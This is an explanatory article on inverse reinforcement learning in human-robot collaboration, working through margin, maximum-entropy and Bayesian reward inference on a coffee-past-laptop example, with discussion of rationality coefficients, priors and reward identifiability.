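# Inferring what a person wants from a few demonstrations or corrections: inverse reinforcement learning and its limits in human-robot collaboration

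## What the robot must infer, and what it has to go on

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. In human-robot collaboration, the robot learns from whatever the person does to show how a task should go, such as guiding the robot's arm through a motion, pushing it off course, picking the better of two motions, or saying something. The robot uses this evidence to estimate the person's goals and trade-offs, then plans its own motions to suit them.

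In the field's stock example, a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a cluttered table, past an open laptop. A person guides the arm through the motion once, and the cup swings wide of the laptop. Several explanations fit this path, as do most mixtures of them. The most obvious is that the person wants liquids kept away from electronics, but they may also have been keeping the cup away from somebody sitting at the table, or just moving the arm in a comfortable way. These explanations call for different behaviour once someone moves the laptop.

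Repeating a demonstration does not necessarily clarify what the person wants. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a user who concentrates on holding the cup upright and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The demonstrations look the same whether the user doesn't care about the laptop or cares but has too much else to attend to. Pushing the robot mid-task is also ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that a person who drags the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could have been what the person wanted.

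### The terms

The standard framework is the Markov decision process, a description of a task that unfolds in steps. A *state* is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, such as the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup, the laptop and the people nearby. An *action* is what the robot or person does in that state. The *transition dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A *trajectory* is one sequence of states and actions, such as one path of the arm from shelf to table.

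Two further terms are easy to confuse. The *reward function* R scores each state or action by how much the person wants it. The *value function* gives the total future reward expected from a state by someone who follows a particular policy from there on:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for a policy with the highest possible value. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from a policy or a handful of trajectories.

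Researchers often describe this as inferring human values or human preferences. The phrase is grander than the thing. In nearly all the robot work it means recovering a reward function for one task, and usually one of a very simple form. The researcher picks a few *features*, measurable aspects of behaviour that may matter to the person, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = θ · φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s).

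Here φ(s) is the list of feature measurements in state s, and θ is the list of *weights* that set how much each feature counts. Merker and colleagues use four features for their coffee task: horizontal distance to the laptop, horizontal distance to the person, height above the table, and how upright the cup is. They score a trajectory τ by adding up the rewards of its states without discounting, so R(τ) = θ · φ(τ), where φ(τ) is the sum of the feature measurements along τ.

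This reduces the problem from learning a score for every configuration of the arm to learning four numbers. It also limits which preferences the robot can represent. Two trajectories with the same feature totals get the same score under every θ, so no choice of weights can express a person's preference for one over the other.

### Where the problem comes from

Stuart Russell raised the problem in a three-page extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Later work builds on the formulation in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which aims to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell wanted to use it to acquire skills from experts and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising.

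They began by characterising every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. Suppose there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state. Label the actions so that the observed policy takes action 1 everywhere. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under action 1, and Pₐ the table under some other action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

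(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

In the formula, the product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value function V of the observed policy, found by solving V = R + γP₁V. Multiplying V by P₁ − Pₐ gives the difference, in each state, between the expected value of the next state under action 1 and under action a. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, action 1 has at least as high an expected next-state value as any other action.

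Many reward functions pass this test. As Jordan Alexander notes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), one of them is the function that is zero everywhere, since every behaviour is optimal when all rewards are zero. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and used rules of thumb to favour reward functions that sharply distinguish the observed policy from its alternatives. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces the problem as "inherently ill-posed". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it in terms of an agent's "policy or observed behavior" and drops the requirement that the behaviour be optimal. This definition better suits a person steering a seven-jointed arm, who is unlikely to act optimally.

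The problem of inferring what people want from their behavior is older than the name "inverse reinforcement learning". Control theorists call it inverse optimal control, and Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, trace it back to work by Kalman in 1964. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate it to revealed preference, the idea in economics and psychology that choices disclose what people prefer. Economists also developed a close relative, dynamic discrete choice, which estimates preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields independently developed much the same mathematics. Economists explained that rational people can look erratic because an outside observer sees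 only part of what they see, so a choice that is optimal given everything the person knows can look random.

### Why not just copy?

A robot could instead imitate the person directly. In *behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, a program learns from examples which action to take in each state. It needs no reward function and, as Rawat and Rust observe, no assumption that the demonstrator is acting optimally. Inferring a reward function requires extra assumptions about the person, so it should offer some benefit that imitation does not.

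The main benefit of learning a reward function is that it can transfer to new situations. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In a small example from Losey and colleagues, a person corrects a robot to move closer to one table, and a robot that has learned a reward function will also move closer to a second table that nobody mentioned. Economists have used the same reasoning for much bigger questions. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over the years, so past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers estimated what car owners wanted, then computed how those owners would behave under tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

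A robot that knows the goal might also do the task better than the person who taught it. Someone guiding a heavy arm wobbles and overshoots. A robot that copied the motion exactly would repeat those errors, whereas one that planned with the right reward function would aim for what the person intended. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits Syed and Schapire (2007) with showing that a game-theoretic version of inverse reinforcement learning can find a policy that may outperform the human's.

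A robot can perform well without having found out what the person wants. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked on tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how the different aims trade off. They proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. That is enough for someone who only wants the task done under the same conditions, but not for someone who wants to know the person's preferences. Skalse and Abate likewise hold that a false reward function can still be useful for imitation, but is not enough for a robot meant to understand its user.

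*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) examines how well copying works on a small budget. Cowling trained four widely used imitation policies on the same demonstrations of one task and ran them on a cheap physical arm. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, ignoring two red balls. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the control task from scratch. SmolVLA and π₀.₅ are vision-language-action models already trained on large collections of robot data. The table gives successes out of attempts.

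| Policy | 12 demos | 25 demos | 50 demos | 100 demos | 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π₀.₅ | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

With 12 demonstrations, the best of the four failed more than half the time, and the other three almost never succeeded. The pretrained π₀.₅ had a large lead over ACT at 12 and 25 demonstrations but no measurable advantage at 100 or 200. Pretraining alone does not guarantee an advantage with few demonstrations, since SmolVLA is also pretrained but did about as badly as ACT at 12 and scored lower at 25. The fine-tuning method matters too. A recipe that adjusted far fewer of π₀.₅'s parameters succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts across all demonstration counts, compared with 130 of 200 for the recipe in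 the table.

Copying can pick up accidental features of the demonstrations. The demonstrations began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy, trained on the untrimmed recordings, never started moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pause, that fell to 15 of 150, and the table shows the results for this trimmed version. The policy had most likely learned to stay still when it was at the starting position. A reward function based on where the ball ends up would give an arm no reason to wait. Copying doesn't always cause this failure, though, since ACT and π₀.₅ learned from the same untrimmed recordings and never froze.

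The study covers one task, one arm and one operator. Every model trained for the same number of steps regardless of the amount of data, so the flattening at 100 and 200 demonstrations may partly reflect too little training. A more important limitation is that Cowling did not test any method that infers a reward function. The results show that copying is hard with a dozen examples, but not that inference would do better. Getting a ball into a basket is also a much simpler goal than keeping away from a laptop without taking too long.

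### What the person provides

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat everything a person does to teach or stop a robot as a choice from a set of options, where the person tends to choose options that lead to higher reward. Kinds of input differ in which options the set contains.

In a *demonstration*, the person produces a whole trajectory, and the options are all the trajectories they could have produced. In a *comparison*, the person picks one of two trajectories the robot shows them, so the robot knows exactly what the options were. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, favour comparisons because they take little effort, but each answer carries at most one bit of information. With a linear reward function and a person who never errs, an answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane but doesn't distinguish among those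 on the other side.

A *physical correction* is a push or pull on the moving robot. Traditional controllers treat it as a disturbance and return to the planned path as soon as the person lets go, so the person may have to push again. Losey and colleagues treat it as evidence that the plan was wrong. To interpret the push, the robot has to translate it into a trajectory, for instance by bending its planned path smoothly through the point the person moved it to, and then compare that trajectory with the ones other pushes would have produced.

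*Words* also need translating. A sentence such as "don't go over the water" has no reward of its own, so Jeon and colleagues map it to the trajectories that fit the description. *Stopping the robot* is informative too, because the person could have left it running. The robot can infer that they preferred the motion so far, followed by standing still, to whatever it was about to do.

Ngui and colleagues add another kind of input, in which the person moves the laptop while the robot's path stays fixed, so that only the moved object can explain the change. So far they have tested the idea on inputs they generated themselves, not with outside users.

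Robots usually have few demonstrations or corrections to learn from. In simulation, Merker and colleagues start from ten demonstrations and add between zero and five more. In their study with twelve people and a real arm, each participant gave three demonstrations per task under each way of asking, which the researchers combined with a fixed initial set. "Sparse" in this literature often means one to ten inputs. By contrast, in the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. No one will demonstrate a task to a robot that many times, so the robot has to make up for the missing data with assumptions.

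### What the inference takes for granted

The standard methods rest on six assumptions.

- The features are known: the robot starts with a list that includes everything the person cares about, as both papers by Merker and colleagues assume.
- The dynamics and the discount factor are known: the robot can predict where each action leads, and it knows how steeply the person discounts the future, although Skalse and Abate cite a good deal of behavioural research suggesting that people do not discount by a constant factor per step at all.
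- The human model is known: some formula correctly links the person's reward function to their behaviour, usually by supposing that they choose the best option with a bit of noise.
- The choice set is known: the robot has the right idea of what else the person could have done, which Jeon and colleagues flag as a risk whenever nobody has spelled the options out.
- The reward function is fixed: Losey and colleagues hold θ constant in their equations while granting that people's objectives can change from task to task and even from day to day.
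- The person acts as if unobserved: they do the task just as they would alone, and do not, for example, swing the cup absurdly wide of the laptop to make sure the robot gets the point.

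## How demonstrations are turned into weights

A simplified version of the coffee task can be solved by hand. The arm can take one of three paths past the laptop. Each path has a length and an exposure, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the cup endangers the laptop. The person's reward for a path is −(length + w × exposure). The weight w, which the robot doesn't know, is the extra length the person would accept to avoid one unit of exposure.

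| Path | Length | Exposure | Cost if w = 0 | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Slight detour | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Wide detour | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Suppose the person demonstrates the slight detour once. It beats the direct path when 1.5 + 0.4w is less than 1 + w, which means w is above 0.83. It beats the wide detour when w is below 2.25. If the person never makes mistakes, w is between 0.83 and 2.25. If they sometimes do, one demonstration doesn't strictly rule out any value. Three methods from the 2000s deal with this uncertainty about w in different ways, and robot researchers still build on them.

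### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng do not need to find w. With a linear reward function, the value of a policy is the weights multiplied by its *feature expectations*, the discounted feature totals it produces on average. Two policies with nearly the same feature expectations therefore have nearly the same value under any weights of limited size, so a robot that matches the person's totals does about as well as the person, whatever the person wanted. As Toussaint (2024) points out in the lecture slides *Inverse RL*, the method takes only these totals from the demonstrations.

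The algorithm builds up a list of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the margin is close to zero.

In the three-path example, suppose the list starts with the direct path. The demonstration, which is the slight detour, is 0.5 longer and has 0.6 less exposure, so the first weights are proportional to +0.5 for length and −0.6 for exposure. These weights reward the arm for travelling further, which is absurd, but they do rank the demonstration above the direct path. The best path under them is the wide detour, which joins the list. The next weights must make the demonstration beat both listed paths, and the margin is widest at w = 1.4, where the direct path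 and the wide detour both cost 2.4 and the slight detour costs 2.06. The slight detour is now the best path, so its totals match the demonstration's and the algorithm stops.

From one demonstration, the method returns a list of policies, at least one of which does nearly as well as the person. Someone must then pick one, or the robot can choose among them at random in proportions that match the totals. The weights are a by-product, and the value 1.4 comes from the geometry of the margin. A person with w = 0.9 or w = 2.2 would have given the same demonstration.

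In 2004 Abbeel and Ng tried the method in a driving simulator, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles, and the learned policies reproduced all five. The weights mostly made sense. Collisions had a negative weight when the driver was careful and a strongly positive one when the driver was hitting as many cars as possible. But one of the two researchers did the driving, and they chose each final policy by inspection. Nobody had written down a true reward function, so they could not check whether the weights were right.

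### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that matching totals does not determine the behaviour, because many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same totals. Margin methods also have trouble with imperfect demonstrators. If the person takes the slight detour four times and the direct path once, no value of w makes both paths strictly the best.

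Their solution is to model the person as choosing paths at random, with probabilities that match the demonstrated totals and are otherwise as spread out as possible. "Spread out" here means having the highest entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. When each action has a predictable result, this requirement leads to one formula:

P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · φ(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · φ(τ′)) over every possible path τ′.

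Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. This is the human model that researchers call *Boltzmann rationality*. They often write it with a separate *rationality coefficient*, β:

P(τ | w) = exp(−β × cost of τ) / Z.

At β = 0 the person picks paths at random, and as β grows they pick the best path more reliably. Ziebart and colleagues' formula has no β because their weights already include it as a factor. Doubling β and halving every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged, so demonstrations alone can't determine β and the weights separately unless the scale is fixed. The three-path example fixes the scale by setting the weight on length to 1.

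Dividing by the normalising sum Z makes a path's probability depend on how it compares with the alternatives. Without Z, a robot that saw the slight detour would favour w = 0, because any exposed path scores best when exposure carries no penalty.

To fit the weights, the method maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The slope of the log-likelihood has a simple form: the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals the model expects. With β = 2 and w = 1, the model gives the direct path a probability of 37%, the slight detour 46% and the wide detour 17%. The expected exposure is

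0.374 × 1.0 + 0.457 × 0.4 + 0.168 × 0 = 0.557.

The person's exposure was only 0.4, so w should go up. At w = 3, the expected exposure is 0.164, which is below 0.4, so w should come down. The expected exposure equals the person's at w ≈ 1.60, where the model gives the slight detour a probability of 50%.

From a single demonstration, this method returns one best guess and a set of predicted probabilities, with no measure of how uncertain the guess is. If β and the weight on length are also free, the fit doesn't converge. The slight detour is the best path for some values of w, so scaling up all the weights keeps pushing its probability towards 100%. The fit ends up describing someone who never makes mistakes, based on one example. A penalty on large weights prevents this, and the optimiser that Ziebart and colleagues used has a similar effect.

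Computing Z is the main practical difficulty. It has three terms here, but the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path by making two passes over the states. The backward pass starts at the destination and sums, for each state, the exponentiated rewards of all paths from there to the destination, which gives the probability of each action. The forward pass then computes the expected number of visits to each state, and from these the expected features. Even this isn't possible for an arm moving through continuous space, so researchers approximate Z, for example from a sample of trajectories.

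Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They fitted costs for 22 road features on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest from their start and end points. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 75.3% for a margin method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gain is modest, and it measures how well the model predicts routes rather than what the drivers wanted. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) still uses the same model to learn weights for a robot arm that carries coffee past a laptop.

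### Bayesian inference

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a typical problem contains too little information to justify a single answer. They start with a *prior*, a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and use Bayes' rule to update it:

P(reward function | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | reward function) × P(reward function).

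The result is the *posterior*, a probability for each reward function given what the person did.

In the three-path example, suppose w is 0, 1 or 3, each equally likely at first, and β = 2. The next table gives exp(−2 × cost) for each path, the sum of these values, Z, and the probability of the slight detour, which is its value divided by Z. The sums are calculated from unrounded values.

| | Direct | Slight detour | Wide detour | Z | P(slight detour) |
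|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.1353 | 0.0498 | 0.0082 | 0.1934 | 0.257 |
| w = 1 | 0.0183 | 0.0224 | 0.0082 | 0.0489 | 0.457 |
| w = 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0045 | 0.0082 | 0.0131 | 0.345 |

The three priors are equal, so they cancel. The last column adds up to 1.060, and dividing each entry by that total gives the posterior after one slight detour:

- w = 0: 0.257 / 1.060 = 24%
- w = 1: 0.457 / 1.060 = 43%
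- w = 3: 0.345 / 1.060 = 33%

The robot has learned very little from one demonstration. The probability that the person cares a great deal about the laptop is still 33%, the starting value, because even someone who cares that much would take the slight detour about a third of the time.

If the person takes the slight detour five times and the choices are independent, each probability is raised to the fifth power, giving 0.00113, 0.02001 and 0.00491. Dividing each by their sum, 0.02604, gives a posterior of 4% for w = 0, 77% for w = 1 and 19% for w = 3. Even after five identical demonstrations, there is almost a one in five chance that the person would have preferred the wide detour.

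Ramachandran and Amir apply the formula to single actions instead of whole paths. They score an action by its *optimal Q-value*, the total future reward from taking it and then acting as well as possible. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first step. Scoring whole paths gives each route a probability of one third, but scoring actions gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, because the robot splits the probability at the first fork and then splits one half again. The same demonstration can therefore count as stronger or weaker evidence depending on where the routes fork.

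Bayes' rule takes a few lines of arithmetic with three candidate weights, but nobody can compute the posterior exactly when every state has its own reward. Ramachandran and Amir approximate it with a random walk through reward functions that visits each one in proportion to its probability. This requires solving for the best policy repeatedly as the reward changes. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) improves on that sampler by walking through Q-values instead, because computing rewards from Q-values takes one step, while computing Q-values from rewards requires solving the whole planning problem.

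Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the Q-values but replace the random walk with a neural network that outputs an approximate posterior. Theirs is the first Bayesian method to learn from raw pixels, which it does in two Atari games. They also observe that large real-world applications, such as Google Maps routing and self-driving cars, generally still learn a single reward function. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that most algorithms before theirs amount to finding the posterior's most probable reward function under some prior.

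### Other kinds of input

The same arithmetic works for pushes, comparisons and remarks, since Jeon and colleagues treat them all as choices. They write C for the choice set and ψ for the *grounding function*, which turns each option into a trajectory the robot can score. The probability that the person picks option c is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), summing over every option c′ in C.

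The same behaviour can support different conclusions about the weights when the person has different options. Suppose the robot shows the person the direct path and the slight detour, and the person picks the slight detour. With β = 2, the probability of that choice is 27% if w = 0, 55% if w = 1 and 93% if w = 3. With equal priors, the posterior probabilities of these weights are 15%, 31% and 53%, whereas the demonstration of the same path gave 24%, 43% and 33%. The difference arises because the wide detour wasn't available in the comparison, so the fact that the person didn't choose it isn't evidence against w = 3.

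The same calculation gives the wrong result when the robot assumes the wrong choice set. Suppose the person wanted to demonstrate the wide detour but couldn't push the arm that far. The robot would compute 24%, 43% and 33% instead of 15%, 31% and 53%, and would underestimate how much the person cares about the laptop.

Instructions can also be treated as choices from a set. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The robot can infer this if the choice set includes the other instructions the person could have given. Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to praise and punishment. People tend to judge a robot against their expectations, so a punishment means that they preferred the trajectory they had expected. The state of a room can also count as a choice. If a carpet lies between the robot and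 its goal and nobody has ever walked on it, people have probably been avoiding it on purpose.

Once all inputs have the same form, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, if they are independent given the reward function. Suppose that after the single demonstration the robot offers a choice between the slight and wide detours, and the person again picks the slight one. The posterior moves from 24%, 43% and 33% to 33%, 49% and 18%. The answer nearly halves the probability of w = 3 because the question directly tests whether the person would have liked to go wider.

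### How much confidence comes from beta

All these percentages assume β = 2, which nobody measured. The next table shows the results for other values of β. Each cell gives the probabilities of w = 0, 1 and 3, in that order.

| β | After one slight detour | After five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32%, 34%, 34% | 25%, 36%, 39% |
| 2 | 24%, 43%, 33% | 4%, 77%, 19% |
| 5 | 9%, 70%, 21% | under 0.1%, 99.7%, 0.3% |
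| 10 | 1%, 93%, 6% | w = 1 almost certain |

The person gives the same single demonstration in every row, but the robot learns almost nothing from it with β = 0.5 and is 93% sure with β = 10. A robot's stated confidence therefore partly reflects what its designers assumed about the person.

Jeon and colleagues offer some justification for the formula by deriving it for a person who settles for options within some average distance of the best and otherwise chooses as unpredictably as possible. A person who tolerates a bigger shortfall has a lower β. But the derivation does not determine how big a shortfall a particular person tolerates while steering a particular robot arm. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work usually left β out, effectively setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind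 of input.

They argue that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it, and they found this in simulated grid worlds. A robot with a high β treats slips as deliberate. If the person above has w = 3 but takes the slight detour once by mistake, the robot still gives w = 3 a probability of 33% at β = 2, but only 6% at β = 10.

Their proof that a low β is harmless when the person never errs is wrong, though. They conclude that the true reward function always remains a best fit, but they leave out the normalising sum, which differs from one reward function to another. The three paths are a counterexample. Someone with w = 1 who never errs takes the slight detour every time. At β = 0.5 that choice has a probability of 36.6% under w = 1 and 37.3% under w = 3, so w = 3 fits better. This happens because at low β the formula favours whichever weight gives the chosen path the most reward relative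 to the average path, and w = 3 gives the direct path a very low reward. With five demonstrations the error hardly matters, since the posterior is nearly flat, but after a hundred perfect demonstrations the robot would be about 85% sure of the wrong answer. The advice to err towards a low β is therefore sensible only for a robot with few demonstrations.

A better option is to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a goal, measured how well they pursued it, and fitted β to the results. In a grid-world study with seven people, controls that slipped made demonstrations hard to give. The fitted β led to better inferences from demonstrations than the default of 1, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. In simulation, fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were unrealistically optimistic about outcomes.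 The study's sample was small, and the procedure assumes that people err as much when pursuing an assigned goal as when pursuing their own.

β also affects which questions are worth asking. Jeon and colleagues had found that demonstrations told the robot most at the start and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that this depends on the person. For someone very error-prone, a comparison is more informative even at the outset, because a noisy choice between two well-chosen options reveals more than a noisy choice among all of them.

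More recent work no longer assumes a single β per person. Merker and colleagues use one for each feature, so that a robot can attribute erratic distances from the laptop to inattention rather than indifference. They use a separate set of values for demonstrations given after the robot has drawn the person's attention to a neglected feature. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) applies the Boltzmann formula twice, once to the person's choice of plan and once to how well they carry it out, which separates choosing a poor route from following a good one unsteadily. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns training language models from human judgements, sets β for each judgement according to its likely reliability. All three approaches model the person more realistically, but they also add more numbers that someone has to estimate or assume.

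### What the prior supplies

When demonstrations are scarce, the robot's inference depends heavily on its prior assumptions. The strongest is usually the list of features. A list containing only length and exposure gives zero prior probability to every preference that involves anything else, and no amount of data can raise a probability from zero. If the list contained only length, the robot would have to treat the detour as a mistake.

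A robot needs much less data when it starts with the right list of features. In a grid world with 64 regions, only a few of which carried any reward, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they specified which regions those were. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* similarly argues that the few inputs a user can give are enough for a robot learning on the job only if it considers a small set of reward functions. Experts usually write the features by hand, though robots can also learn them from data or get them from a language model.

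The prior can favour some weights in the list over others. Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different tasks, such as one that makes near-zero rewards likely for most states, or one that makes a few valuable goals likely among many poor states. In their simulated adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of similar situations recovered the true rewards better than priors that treated every situation separately.

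A robot could also learn its prior from other people or earlier tasks. Suppose its previous users mostly protected their laptops, so it starts with 10% on w = 0, 30% on w = 1 and 60% on w = 3. After one slight detour the posterior is 7%, 37% and 56%, so the prior still outweighs the current person's behaviour. After five it is 1%, 66% and 32%, and the person's behaviour outweighs the prior. The drawback is that people with unusual preferences have to give more demonstrations. If someone who doesn't care about the laptop takes the direct path once, a robot with equal priors would put 64% on w = 0. With the learned prior, the robot still favours w = 1 and switches to w = 0 only after a second direct path.

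Researchers rarely write such a prior down as a table. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes two families of methods. *Multi-task* methods train on many tasks at once and share what the tasks have in common, typically a learned set of features. *Meta-learning* methods train for fast adaptation, for instance by finding starting parameters that need only a few adjustments for each new task. Both need earlier tasks to train on and assume that the new task resembles them.

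Forsey-Smerek and colleagues instead ask about the shared part directly. Their robot shows someone two situations and asks which one better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. It can learn from the answers, for example, that this distance doesn't matter when the stove is off, and then reuse that knowledge for any task that involves the stove. With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as multi-task methods to reach the same accuracy. With only five to ten questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. But the simulated users' true rewards were built from the same kind of context-adjusted features that the method learns, and they answered according to the same choice formula that it assumes. These conditions favour the method, and real users may not meet them.

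### Planning with the result

Once the robot has weights, it uses ordinary planning to search for the trajectory with the highest reward. With the three original paths, the choice of method hardly matters, because the margin method's 1.4, the maximum-entropy method's 1.6 and the Bayesian method's most probable value of 1 all give the slight detour the highest reward.

The differences appear when the scene changes. Suppose a box now blocks the slight detour. The robot can take the direct path, with length 1.0 and exposure 1.0, or a new detour with length 2.2 and no exposure. After one demonstration, the most probable weight is w = 1. With that weight, length plus weighted exposure is 2.0 for the direct path and 2.2 for the new detour, so a robot that plans with only this weight carries the coffee over the laptop.

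Weighing all three possible values of w gives the opposite answer. Going direct is a mistake only if w = 3, which has probability 0.326, but it is then 1.8 worse than going round, so its expected regret is 0.326 × 1.8 = 0.59. Going round is 1.2 worse than going direct if w = 0 and 0.2 worse if w = 1, so its expected regret is 0.243 × 1.2 + 0.431 × 0.2 = 0.38. Going round therefore has the lower expected regret, even though it is probably not what the person would choose.

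Ramachandran and Amir prove that planning with the average reward function minimises the expected loss. Here the average weight is 0.431 × 1 + 0.326 × 3 = 1.41, which puts the direct path at 2.41 and the way round at 2.2. The average only makes sense because all three hypotheses measure cost in units of path length. A single weight can therefore be enough for acting once, provided it is the right one. The margin method's 1.4 would also have sent the arm round the laptop, but 0.9, which explains the demonstration equally well, would have sent it along the direct path.

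Keeping the whole distribution also lets the robot act more cautiously than the average would suggest. If the way round were 3.5 long, the average would favour the direct path, but a robot that concentrates on the worst third of the possibilities would still go round, because the direct path counts as 4.0 if w = 3. Bajgar and colleagues use their posterior for such cautious policies and for deciding which demonstration to ask for next. A robot with only a best guess can't tell when a question would be worth the person's time.

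However, the distribution covers only the explanations on the robot's list. If the person was really steering round someone sitting beside the laptop, the robot would still assign a 77% probability to w = 1 after five slight detours.

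## Proofs about what unlimited observation leaves undetermined

However long a robot watches someone, some facts about what they want may never show in their behaviour. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited observation would single it out. To study this, theorists assume the robot knows the person's exact policy and the exact transition probabilities, which it never would in practice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, justify this assumption by noting that if every action keeps recurring in every state, the observed frequencies converge on both. More demonstrations cannot remove any uncertainty about the reward that remains under this assumption.

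### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some of that uncertainty is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state's reward, doesn't change what an optimal person does. Multiplying is like switching from dollars to cents. Adding is safe only when the task runs indefinitely or for a fixed time. If the task ends when a robot arm reaches its target, a bonus for every step would reward the arm for taking longer.

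The zero reward function fits an optimal person's behaviour in every environment, because any behaviour is optimal for someone with no preferences. No experiment can therefore rule it out. Amin and Singh let the robot discard it anyway, since the robot can't disappoint someone with no preferences by guessing wrong. Under the noisy human models, observation can rule out zero reward, because someone with zero reward would take every action equally often.

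*Potential shaping* is more troublesome. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the cup can be near the laptop or far from it, and at each step the arm either leaves the cup where it is or moves it to the other position. The person's reward is 1 for each step that starts with the cup far from the laptop and 0 for each step that starts with it near, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 0 when the cup is near the laptop and 20 when it is far.

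| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to near | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near to far | 0 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 18 |
| Far to far | 1 | 18 − 20 = −2 | −1 |
| Far to near | 1 | −20 | −19 |

The original reward describes someone who likes the cup to be far away, and the shaped reward describes someone who is penalised for every step it stays there, yet both lead to the same behaviour. When the cup is near, moving away is worth 9 and waiting one step first is worth 8.1 under either reward. When it is far, staying is worth 10 and moving back for one step is worth 9.1 under the original reward, compared with −10 and −10.9 under the shaped one. The better action is always worth 0.9 more, so a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 would take it 86% of the time in both cases.

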